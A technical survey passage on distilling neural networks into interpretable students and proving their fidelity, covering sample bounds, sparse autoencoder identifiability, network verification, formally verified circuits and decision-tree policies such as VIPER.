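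These bad cases depend on enormous target classes. The class in the example has 2ᵐ students, most of which have no short description. For any class with a finite number |G| of students, Hoeffding's inequality shows that

n = (2/ε²)·ln(2|G|/δ)

samples are enough, because every student's observed error is then within ε/2 of its true error. There are about 6 × 10⁴¹ ways to write down a tree with fifteen questions about 100 bits, but the formula contains only the logarithm of this number. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 2 million samples are enough for any network and any distribution. The network labels them itself, so this is affordable in many applications. What nobody can afford is to try 6 × 10⁴¹ trees, and this is why the tree theorem needs help from the network's features.

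Many students have continuous settings, such as a cut-off in a blood test, which makes the class infinite. For ordinary learning, the VC dimension then determines how many samples are necessary, up to a constant factor. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "answer 1 if x is at least t" have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single input either label but can never label a smaller number 1 and a larger one 0. Agnostic learning takes about (VC dimension + ln(1/δ))/ε² samples, and distillation never needs more samples than learning.

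Distillation may need far fewer samples, however, so Boix-Adserà looked for a better measure and tried discarding any student whose mistakes include all of another student's mistakes, then taking the VC dimension of what remains. This gives a valid upper limit on the number of samples needed, but it can be infinite even when distillation needs none. Suppose a class includes 2,000 students that are each wrong on exactly one input, a different one for each student. If an algorithm picks one of them at random, its error averages at most 1/2,000, so the chance that the error exceeds 1% is at most 5%. The algorithm needs no samples whatever other students the class contains, and those other students can make the measure infinite.

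Fan Chen and Sasha Rakhlin pointed out to Boix-Adserà that agnostic distillation is equivalent to a problem that Shai Ben-David and colleagues studied in 2017. Ben-David's group proved that, for some infinite classes, the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove that the problem is solvable. Therefore no property that can be checked on finite sets of inputs, as the VC dimension can, determines which classes allow agnostic distillation with a finite number of samples. This rules out a general theory but has little effect on practice, because the formula for finite classes still holds.

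### Which parts of the tree theorem need bits

The theorem for decision trees guarantees an efficient search, and it relies on a finite list of candidate features that can be built up one condition at a time, a limit on how many of them pass the linear probe, and a fast way to assemble those that pass.

The assembly step carries over most easily. It works because each leaf contributes separately to the tree's agreement with the network, and this is true whatever the questions are about. It even works when the network f outputs numbers. The best value for a leaf S is the average of f over the inputs that reach it, and the tree's squared error is then

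E[f²] − sum over leaves of (E[f·AND_S])²/P(S),

where E is the average over inputs and P(S) is the share of inputs that reach S. Dynamic programming can maximise this sum as before.

The limit on passing features doesn't need bits either. Take any features g₁, g₂, … that are orthonormal, which means that each has a mean square of 1 and the product of any two averages to zero. Suppose N of them are linear in the representation, so that wᵢ·φ(x) = gᵢ(x) with ‖wᵢ‖ ≤ τ. The counting argument for clauses then works with gᵢ in place of the parity. A parity has a coefficient of only ±2⁻ᵏ in its clause, but gᵢ has a coefficient of 1 in itself, so the limit is simpler:

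N ≤ τ²·E‖φ‖².

For example, the waves √2·cos(πjx), for j = 1, 2, 3, …, are orthonormal when x is uniform between 0 and 1. With τ = 3 and E‖φ‖² = 10, a network can represent at most 90 of them. If the probes are allowed a root-mean-square error of up to η < 1, the limit becomes τ²·E‖φ‖²/(1 − η)².

A similar limit holds for features that aren't orthonormal if each has a correlation of at least a with a member of an orthonormal family, with a different member for each feature. The limit is then τ²·E‖φ‖²/a². The Boolean argument is the special case where the orthonormal family consists of parities and a = 2⁻ᵏ for a clause with k literals.

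### Cut-offs on a continuous input

A natural feature of a measurement x is whether it reaches some cut-off t, and the argument fails for such features. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1. The features "x is at least 0.50" and "x is at least 0.51" differ on only 1% of inputs. If a network has one neuron that computes the first, a probe that allows a mean squared error of 0.01 accepts all of the infinitely many cut-offs from 0.49 to 0.51.

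The limit fails even when the fit must be exact. For example, a network could divide the range of x into halves, quarters, eighths and so on, down to 1,024 equal parts, with one neuron for each piece that is 1 when x lies in it and 0 otherwise. Exactly ten neurons are active for any x, so ‖φ‖² = 10. For each of the 1,023 boundaries between the smallest pieces, at most ten pieces, no two the same size, exactly cover the range below it. A weight vector with at most ten 1s therefore represents each such cut-off exactly, with τ² = 10. Orthonormal features would be limited to 10 × 10 = 100, but this network represents 1,023 cut-offs.

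A grid restores part of the guarantee. Divide the range of each input into K cells of equal probability, and allow only conditions that put the input in some run of neighbouring cells. This makes the list of candidates finite. Suppose also that the inputs are independent. If a condition holds with probability p, subtract p from it, so that it averages to zero. Products of these shifted conditions over different sets of inputs are then uncorrelated, just as parities are. Repeating the Boolean argument with them gives

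number of representable clauses about k inputs ≤ (K²(K + 2)/2)ᵏ·τ²·E‖φ‖².

With K = 2, this is the Boolean limit, 8ᵏ·τ²·E‖φ‖². With K = 10, the factor 8ᵏ becomes 600ᵏ. As before, the total number of inputs does not appear in the limit, so irrelevant measurements add little to the search.

Rounding cut-offs to a grid makes the student less accurate. If the network's cut-off is 0.537 and the nearest grid point is 0.5, that one question can make the student wrong on 3.7% of inputs. Keeping the total rounding error of a fifteen-question tree below 1% would require up to 750 cells per input, and the factor in the limit would grow to about 2 × 10⁸ for each input in the clause. The probe must also tolerate some error, because the network represents the cut-off 0.537 rather than 0.5. Any clause that holds on a smaller share of inputs than this tolerance then passes with w = 0, so a search over a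 grid has to stop at clauses that few inputs reach.

Real measurements are rarely independent, but the probes can combine values at random because the network accepts any combination. The linear representation hypothesis then has to hold on implausible inputs too, such as a newborn who weighs 90 kilograms, and nothing in training encourages that.

### When a sparse autoencoder finds the true features

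Even a grid doesn't help with photographs and text, because a cut-off on one pixel means almost nothing. A sparse autoencoder can supply candidate features, and several papers from 2025 and 2026 prove that it finds the true features under certain conditions. They all assume that true features exist, meaning that each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list (the dictionary). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that classical results of this type assume a known dictionary and a correct model of the data, whereas a sparse autoencoder has to learn its dictionary from the activations of a nonlinear network.

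The simplest case is extreme sparsity, where nearly every activation vector contains at most one feature. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that in this case, if the autoencoder is large enough, the best autoencoder recovers all the features and is essentially unique. When activation vectors contain more features at once, some features can shrink or vanish.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, allow several features at a time. Their first theorem is about whether the data determine the features at all. It assumes that

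- each activation vector combines at most s of the n features, with positive strengths, and s stays fixed as n grows
- the features' directions are nearly perpendicular
- among the examples that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature is far below 1/√n.

Any other list of features that explains the data under the same conditions must then be nearly identical, except that it may split a feature into several. The third condition is hard to meet because, with 10,000 features, any two must occur together far less than 1% of the time, yet a text about Wimbledon is usually also about tennis. In simulations with 256 features, recovery dropped sharply as this share approached 1/√n, or about 6%.

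Their second theorem is about training, and they believe it is the first proof that a training method for sparse autoencoders recovers every feature. It adds more assumptions. The features point in random directions and are about equally common, each neuron's threshold stays fixed, and the autoencoder's output is scaled down so far that its neurons learn independently of each other. It also needs a huge number of neurons, roughly

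n·(1/p)ˢ

when the s features in each example are equally strong, where p is the share of examples on which a neuron is active. With 10,000 features, three per example and p = 0.001, that is 10¹³ neurons. In simulations, a few neurons per feature were enough. Chen and colleagues explain the difference by the independence assumption. In ordinary training, once one neuron has learned a feature, that feature disappears from the reconstruction error, so other neurons don't learn it again. The proof leaves this out.

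*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves a weaker property that is easier to test, that two training runs agree. It first shows that a stable dictionary isn't enough. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, and each input may use up to two entries. The activations (1, 1) can then be written as the first entry plus the second, or as √2 times the third. Two autoencoders with this dictionary could rebuild every input perfectly and still use different features for the same input.

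Their condition for avoiding this involves vectors z of entry strengths that are non-zero only on entries active for one of two inputs. For a dictionary D and a small δ, every such z must satisfy

(1 − δ)·‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)·‖z‖².

In the example, z = (1, 1, −√2) has squared length 4, but Dz is zero, so the condition fails. The theorem also requires both runs to reconstruct nearly all activations accurately and every entry to appear in enough different combinations. Under these conditions, the difference between the two runs' dictionaries and entry strengths, up to order and sign, goes to zero as the reconstruction error does.

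Nelson and colleagues changed the standard TopK autoencoder in three steps to bring it closer to these conditions. The table shows how much the sets of active entries overlapped between runs, measured as the number of entries active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| | TopK | Negative strengths allowed | Plus a penalty for breaking the condition | Plus a more powerful encoder |
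|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, random directions | 11% | 49% | 49% | 99.7% |
| Artificial data, clustered directions | 15% | 39% | 50% | 87% |
| Language model (Pythia-160M) | 40% | 63% | 53% | 38% |
| Vision model (DINOv2) | 52% | 52% | 59% | 36% |

On artificial data with random directions, the final version behaves as the theorem predicts. On real activations, it gives less consistent results than the standard autoencoder. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the training procedure, because the final version also has the lowest reconstruction error. But that error was 0.148 on the language model, for activations scaled to length 1, and the theorem guarantees little unless the error is close to zero.

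*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) examines whether a dictionary of the wrong size can still recover a model's true features. Suppose M true features describe the model's activations exactly, with at most K active at once, and every combination of K features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths. Then any exact dictionary with fewer than M entries must use at least 2K of them for some inputs. A second theorem covers dictionaries too small to describe the activations exactly. If such a dictionary has the right number of active entries and its reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible, it approximately recovers the features that are most common in its training data, and a larger dictionary recovers more of them.

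Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested the second theorem's predictions on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 entries also appeared in dictionaries of all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 entries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. These results fit the theory, but features could also recur for other reasons, and the theory doesn't predict how many should.

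It also fits the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, where the directions autoencoders found were nearly all common. But that data had so many directions active at once that it probably violates both theories' requirement that small groups of directions be clearly distinguishable.

Hierarchies of features violate the assumptions of most of these theorems. For example, "poodle" never occurs without "dog", which exceeds the limit on co-occurrence in Chen and colleagues' theorems and rules out some of the combinations that Nelson and colleagues need. A third theorem by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg extends their recovery result to hierarchies, and predicts that a large enough dictionary contains both features.

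None of these theorems covers the assembly phase. Building a tree from dictionary entries with the same guarantee as for bits would also require the network to represent combinations of entries linearly, and no theorem establishes when it does. A test on 3,000 fresh inputs can still certify a student built from an autoencoder's features, since the test requires no assumptions about where the features came from.

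### Inputs from a different distribution

All these guarantees assume that the student will be used on inputs from the same distribution D as the samples. Boix-Adserà lists as an open problem how to define distillation so that the two distributions can differ.

A certificate still bounds the error if the new inputs are the same kinds as the old ones in different proportions. If no kind of input is more than B times as common as it was under D, the error is at most B times as large. Suppose a student for medical records has a certified error of 0.1%, and 0.2% of the patients in D are children. The student could be wrong about half of the children without exceeding 0.1% overall. In a children's hospital, where children are 500 times as common, its error could be 50%.

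If the groups are known in advance, one can test each separately. For ten groups, about 5,300 draws from each, with no disagreements, certify with 95% confidence that the error is at most 0.1% in all ten. But if D contains no examples of some kind of input, B is infinite and the certificate gives no limit on the error. Friedman and colleagues' simplified models diverged from the original on inputs of this kind, bracket strings nested more than ten deep.

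## Guarantees for every input in a region

A student can agree with its source network on 99% of inputs and still fail, if the other 1% decides the outcome. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes a simple game in which this happens. In a version with 100 moves, a player starts in the middle of a row of squares. A prize of 300 points lies just below a square near the left end, and one of slightly over 299 points lies at the right end. The source network walks left and then steps down to the larger prize. A student that always walks left makes the same choice as the network on 99 of its 100 moves, but misses the step down and gets nothing. A student that always walks right matches the network on one move in 100 and gets over 299 points.

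Relying on average error also assumes that inputs arrive at random, but an attacker will look for an input that makes the system fail. If the inputs are continuous, no finite number of samples can rule out such an input. A proof over a region covers every input in it, however rare, and needs no assumption about the distribution D, but it guarantees nothing outside the region.

### Bounding a network over a box

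A neural network verifier is a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a description of forbidden outputs, and tries to prove that no input in the region produces a forbidden output. The region is usually a box, with each input number varying within its own interval. To compare a network with a student, one can treat the difference between their outputs as the output to bound.

Suppose a network has one input and two ReLU neurons, and a student is linear:

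f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

g(x) = (x + 1)/3

The network outputs 0 up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. The region is all x from −1 to 2. Three methods give three different limits on the gap:

1. **Separate intervals.** The first neuron lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so f lies between −1 and 2. The student lies between 0 and 1. The gap is therefore at most 2.
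2. **Straight-line bounds.** On this region, ReLU(x) is never above the line 2(x + 1)/3. So f(x) − g(x) is at most (x + 1)/3 − ReLU(x − 1), which is largest at x = 1, where it equals 2/3. A similar calculation gives −2/3 as the lower limit.
3. **Splitting into cases.** Between −1 and 0, between 0 and 1, and between 1 and 2, f − g is a straight line, so its extremes lie at the ends of these intervals. They are −1/3 at x = 0 and 1/3 at x = 1. The gap is therefore at most 1/3, which is exact.

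Computing a separate interval for each model gives a loose limit on their difference because it ignores that both models receive the same x. *ReluDiff* (2020) points out that this approach can't even show that a network equals itself. It instead tracks the differences between corresponding neurons in two similar networks, layer by layer. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) uses limits on such differences to prove that two classifiers give the same top class for every input in a region.

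Splitting is exact, but the number of cases can double with every neuron that may be either on or off. With 100 such neurons, there could be 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so modern verifiers start with straight-line bounds, split only where these are too loose, and return "unknown" if time runs out.

Some students match their teacher exactly on every input, so their guarantees don't require a region or a tolerance. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a method by Vidal and Schiffer that turns a random forest into the smallest decision tree with identical outputs. Finding this tree is NP-hard too, and so is checking whether a given tree matches a given forest.

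### Subnetworks with proofs

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply verification to circuits. Here a circuit is a part of a network that is supposed to produce some behaviour by itself. To run it alone, one has to give the removed components some values, usually zeros or averages, which is another use of patching. Standard methods remove components as long as the circuit's outputs stay close to the network's on a few sample inputs. Hadad and colleagues require a proof instead, and define three families of guarantee:

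- **Input robustness:** the removed components have fixed values, such as zero. For every input within a distance ε of the given examples, the circuit's output is within δ of the network's.
- **Patching robustness:** the circuit's input is one of the given examples, but the removed components can take any values that some input in a region would give them. The circuit's output always stays within δ of the network's output on that example.
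- **Minimality:** the circuit has no unnecessary components, in one of four senses.

A toy network shows how the four senses differ. Its output is 1 if an odd number of its six components are 1. The components are v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = (x₁ XOR x₂) and v₆ = 0. The equal pairs cancel, so the output is always x₂. A circuit works if it also always outputs x₂.

| Minimality | Requirement | Example |
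|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is necessary | v₁, v₆ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks the circuit | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ is not subset-minimal because v₂ and v₃ can go together. (Hadad and colleagues use v₁ to v₅ as their quasi-minimal example, but that circuit is also locally minimal.)

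Their basic algorithm is greedy:

1. Start with the whole network as the circuit.
2. Remove one component, working from the last layer back to the first.
3. Join the original network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and run a verifier to prove that their outputs stay within δ over the region.
4. If the proof succeeds, leave the component out. Otherwise, put it back.
5. Continue until every component has had a turn.

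The algorithm takes one proof attempt per component, but it can keep more components than necessary. Suppose a network computes v₁ − v₂ + v₃, where v₁ and v₂ are both ReLU(x), v₃ is x, and x lies between 0 and 1. Setting any one component to zero changes the output, so the algorithm keeps all three, although v₃ alone gives the same output.

This can't happen if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, a property called monotonicity. The greedy algorithm then always ends with a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds if the proof covers changes to the input and to the patched values at the same time, the patching region contains the input region, and any mixture of activations from different inputs in the patching region also arises from a single input in that region. Under these conditions, a component added back to the circuit takes a value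 that the earlier proof already covered.

The condition on mixtures is hard to meet. If two neurons both compute x, taking one value from the input 0.2 and the other from the input 0.7 gives the pair (0.2, 0.7), which no single input produces. Neurons in a trained network share their inputs, so many mixtures will be impossible for the same reason. When the condition fails, the robustness proofs remain valid, but the guarantee of subset-minimality may not hold.

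Monotonicity also gives a way to find the smallest circuit. A set of components is blocking if removing it from the network breaks the required match. Every working circuit contains at least one member of each blocking set, and the smallest set of components that does so is the smallest working circuit. For example, if the blocking sets were {a} and {b, c}, the smallest circuits would be {a, b} and {a, c}. Listing only the small blocking sets gives a lower limit on circuit size. In tests on handwritten digits with blocking sets of up to three components, some greedy circuits reached this limit.

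### Results on image networks

Hadad and colleagues tested input robustness on four small networks. Three are image classifiers, for digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10), and the fourth steers an aircraft using runway images (TaxiNet). Each circuit covers only the regions around three images. The classifiers' circuits have to match the network's score for the correct class, and the TaxiNet circuits have to match the network's single output.

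| | Digits | Traffic signs | Objects | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 34 neurons | 48 filters | 72 filters | 8 filters |
| Largest change to each pixel (ε) | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| Tolerance (δ) | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.92 |
| Standard method: circuit size | 12.6 | 28.9 | 16.5 | 5.8 |
| Standard method: robust circuits | 19.2% | 27.6% | 46.5% | 9.5% |
| Standard method: time | 0.3 s | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 0.01 s |
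| With proofs: circuit size | 15.8 | 29.6 | 19.2 | 6.8 |
| With proofs: robust circuits | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| With proofs: time | 10 min | 17 min | 50 min | 3 min |

(Hadad and colleagues list 31 components for the digit network, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons add up to 34.)

Most circuits from the standard method therefore differ from the network by more than the tolerance on some input very close to their own examples. Circuits chosen using proofs avoid this and are only slightly larger. However, the standard method tested only the three original images. A fairer competitor would also search for changes to the images that cause such differences while choosing the circuit, which would take far less computation than a proof.

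The results also depend on the criterion for a match between the circuit and the network. A gap of 2.0 in the score for the correct class can change the predicted class. In another test on digits, the circuit had to keep the correct class ahead of the runner-up by at least half the network's original margin. The standard method's circuits averaged 5.2 neurons and passed 73% of the time, while the proven circuits averaged 12.0 neurons.

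Larger regions leave less room for simplification. When each pixel in the digit images could change by 0.05, the proven circuits kept 28.8 of the 34 neurons and took 28 minutes to find. For patching robustness, however, the proven digit circuits were smaller than the standard ones, with 17.0 neurons. The standard circuits had 20.0 neurons when found with zeros and 19.2 when found with averages, and only 58% and 56% of them, respectively, were robust.

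A circuit of this kind is simpler than the network but still consists of the network's own neurons or filters. Someone would have to find out what each one represents before the circuit could be a student built on named features.

### Regions around a sentence

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies similar proofs to features that people can name. It bounds the largest gap between layers of GPT-2 and two kinds of replacement, sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A transcoder imitates an MLP block using a few active dictionary entries. The region at each layer contains the activations produced by replacing words in a sentence with synonyms, and everything between those activations.

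For the autoencoder at layer 1, the error in every coordinate typically stays below 1. The provable limits on this error grow in later layers, but so do the errors that Ladner and Althoff found by directly searching for bad inputs, so loose proofs explain at most part of the growth. Training the layer-6 autoencoder to keep its provable error small cut the limit by about 90% and the average number of active entries by 81%, to 13.9. But of the 20 most active entries for a sentence, only two or three provably remained in the top 20 across the region. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to GPT-2, whose prediction of the next token changed in 21% of cases when they replaced one word with a synonym.

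Each proof covers one layer. Verifiers can't yet propagate a region through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff build each layer's region from sampled activations. The proofs could be combined only if each region contained everything the previous layer can produce, but the region at layer 6 is about five times too small.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, test claims about single attention heads. Earlier work had given two heads in GPT-2 the same label, for attending to an earlier copy of a repeated word. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, they tried to prove that each head's main target stays the same when every coordinate of the token vectors changes by up to 0.0005. They succeeded on all 60 sentences for one head and on only 1 sentence for the other. Part of this difference was visible without proofs, because the weaker head fitted its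 label on only 36 of the 60 original sentences. The regions are very small. Zhang and colleagues estimate that even changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest sentence with one token replaced, so a region of that size contains no other sentence.

### Turning an explanation into a proof of accuracy

An explanation can also help prove how accurate a network is. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head, which attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

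There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so running a network on all of them proves its accuracy. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs based on their explanation, and measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Use the structure of the attention head | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
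| Use the full explanation | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The second proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. The network is right on the input 5, 2, 9, 7 if it is right on every input that ends in 7, has 9 as its largest number and contains only one other value, either 5 or 2. This reduces the number of cases to check from the order of 64⁴ to the order of 64³.

The third proof also uses the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number. The proof must assume the worst values for accuracy wherever the explanation leaves something out. The networks are equally accurate in all three rows, but the shorter proofs can't rule out as many errors. Among proofs of the same length, the limit was tighter for networks whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely. Researchers can therefore use the method to grade an explanation, and *Evaluating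 Explanations* (2025) describes it as a test of both accuracy and simplicity.

The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors add up. The head computes attention by multiplying several matrices. Simplifying the final product causes only a small error. Simplifying each matrix separately would make the proof shorter, but it then has to assume that the separate errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the error is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof establishes nothing useful about accuracy.

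Depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a proof based on a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that uses one set of entries to reconstruct many layers. The error limit grows as follows:

limit after layer l = K × (limit after layer l − 1) + new error at layer l,

where K is the most that a layer can magnify a difference. If K = 2 and every layer adds 0.01, the limit after ten layers is 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1) = 10.23. In reality the errors may largely cancel, but the proof can't use this unless someone explains why they do. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists.

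For a language model with 33 million parameters, the crosscoder gives useful limits within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. Part of the error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. A training penalty raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. This larger share should make these limits easier to prove.

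### Deploying the student

Another option is to use the student in place of the network and prove properties of the student directly. The student is then judged by how well it performs the task, so disagreeing with the network is not a defect in itself. High fidelity doesn't guarantee good performance. Eshbaugh's linear students, for example, predicted worse than models fitted directly to the data.

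Bastani and colleagues take this approach with VIPER, which distils game-playing and control networks into decision trees. Unlike the concept-based students for video games, the trees don't use the network's activations. They test quantities such as the position and speed of a ball. VIPER works in rounds:

1. Let the network play, and record each situation and the network's choice.
2. Train a tree on these records, drawing each situation in proportion to how much the worst possible move there would cost.
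3. Let the tree play, and record what the network would have done in the situations the tree reaches.
4. Add these records to the old ones and train a new tree. After the last round, keep the tree that plays best.

The weighting in step 2 addresses the problem in the 100-move game, where a single mistake is enough to lose. It also makes the trees smaller. On the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes to win every point, compared with 7,967 for a similar method that weights all mistakes equally.

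Decision trees are much easier to verify than neural networks. For five situations in Pong, Bastani and colleagues calculated how far the measurements could change before the tree chose a different move, which took under three seconds per situation. For a neural network trained on the same game, a verifier called Reluplex took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of the situations and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour.

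Bastani and colleagues proved a stronger result for a simplified Pong in which the player faces a wall. A tree with 31 nodes had played perfectly in 50 test games, but the verifier found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moves back and forth and can miss the ball. They fixed this by adding one question at the top of the tree, then proved that whenever the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it returns there within 40 steps. Since the same argument applies after each return, the repaired tree never loses.

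The original network didn't make this mistake, but nobody knows whether it makes others. The repaired tree is the safer choice because of what was proved about it, rather than how closely it copies the network. But the proof depends on an exact model of the game. For a cart that balances a pole, Bastani and colleagues proved safety only for the first ten time steps and with simplified physics.

A tree that a computer can check may still be too large for a person to follow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises this objection against VIPER, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible balance between size and performance.

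In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) rebuilt part of a GPT-2-sized language model so that the part could be verified. Somani removed the model's normalisation layers with little loss of accuracy, replaced selected attention heads with short programs, and retrained only the weights that carry the programs' results. The resulting circuit has three connections and outputs either a single or a double closing quotation mark. In 67 seconds, a verifier proved that the output is correct on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set, and that it stays the same if every final activation changes by up to 0.01.

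This last proof is short because the final step is linear. If the two marks have output weights u and v, changing each activation by up to ε can reduce the gap between their scores by at most ε times the sum of |uᵢ − vᵢ|. If the original gap is larger than this bound, the choice stays the same.

The proof applies to the rebuilt model, not Somani's original. Rebuilding also doesn't always produce a small circuit. For the closely related task of choosing a closing bracket, Somani found an exact circuit only by keeping all 144 attention heads.
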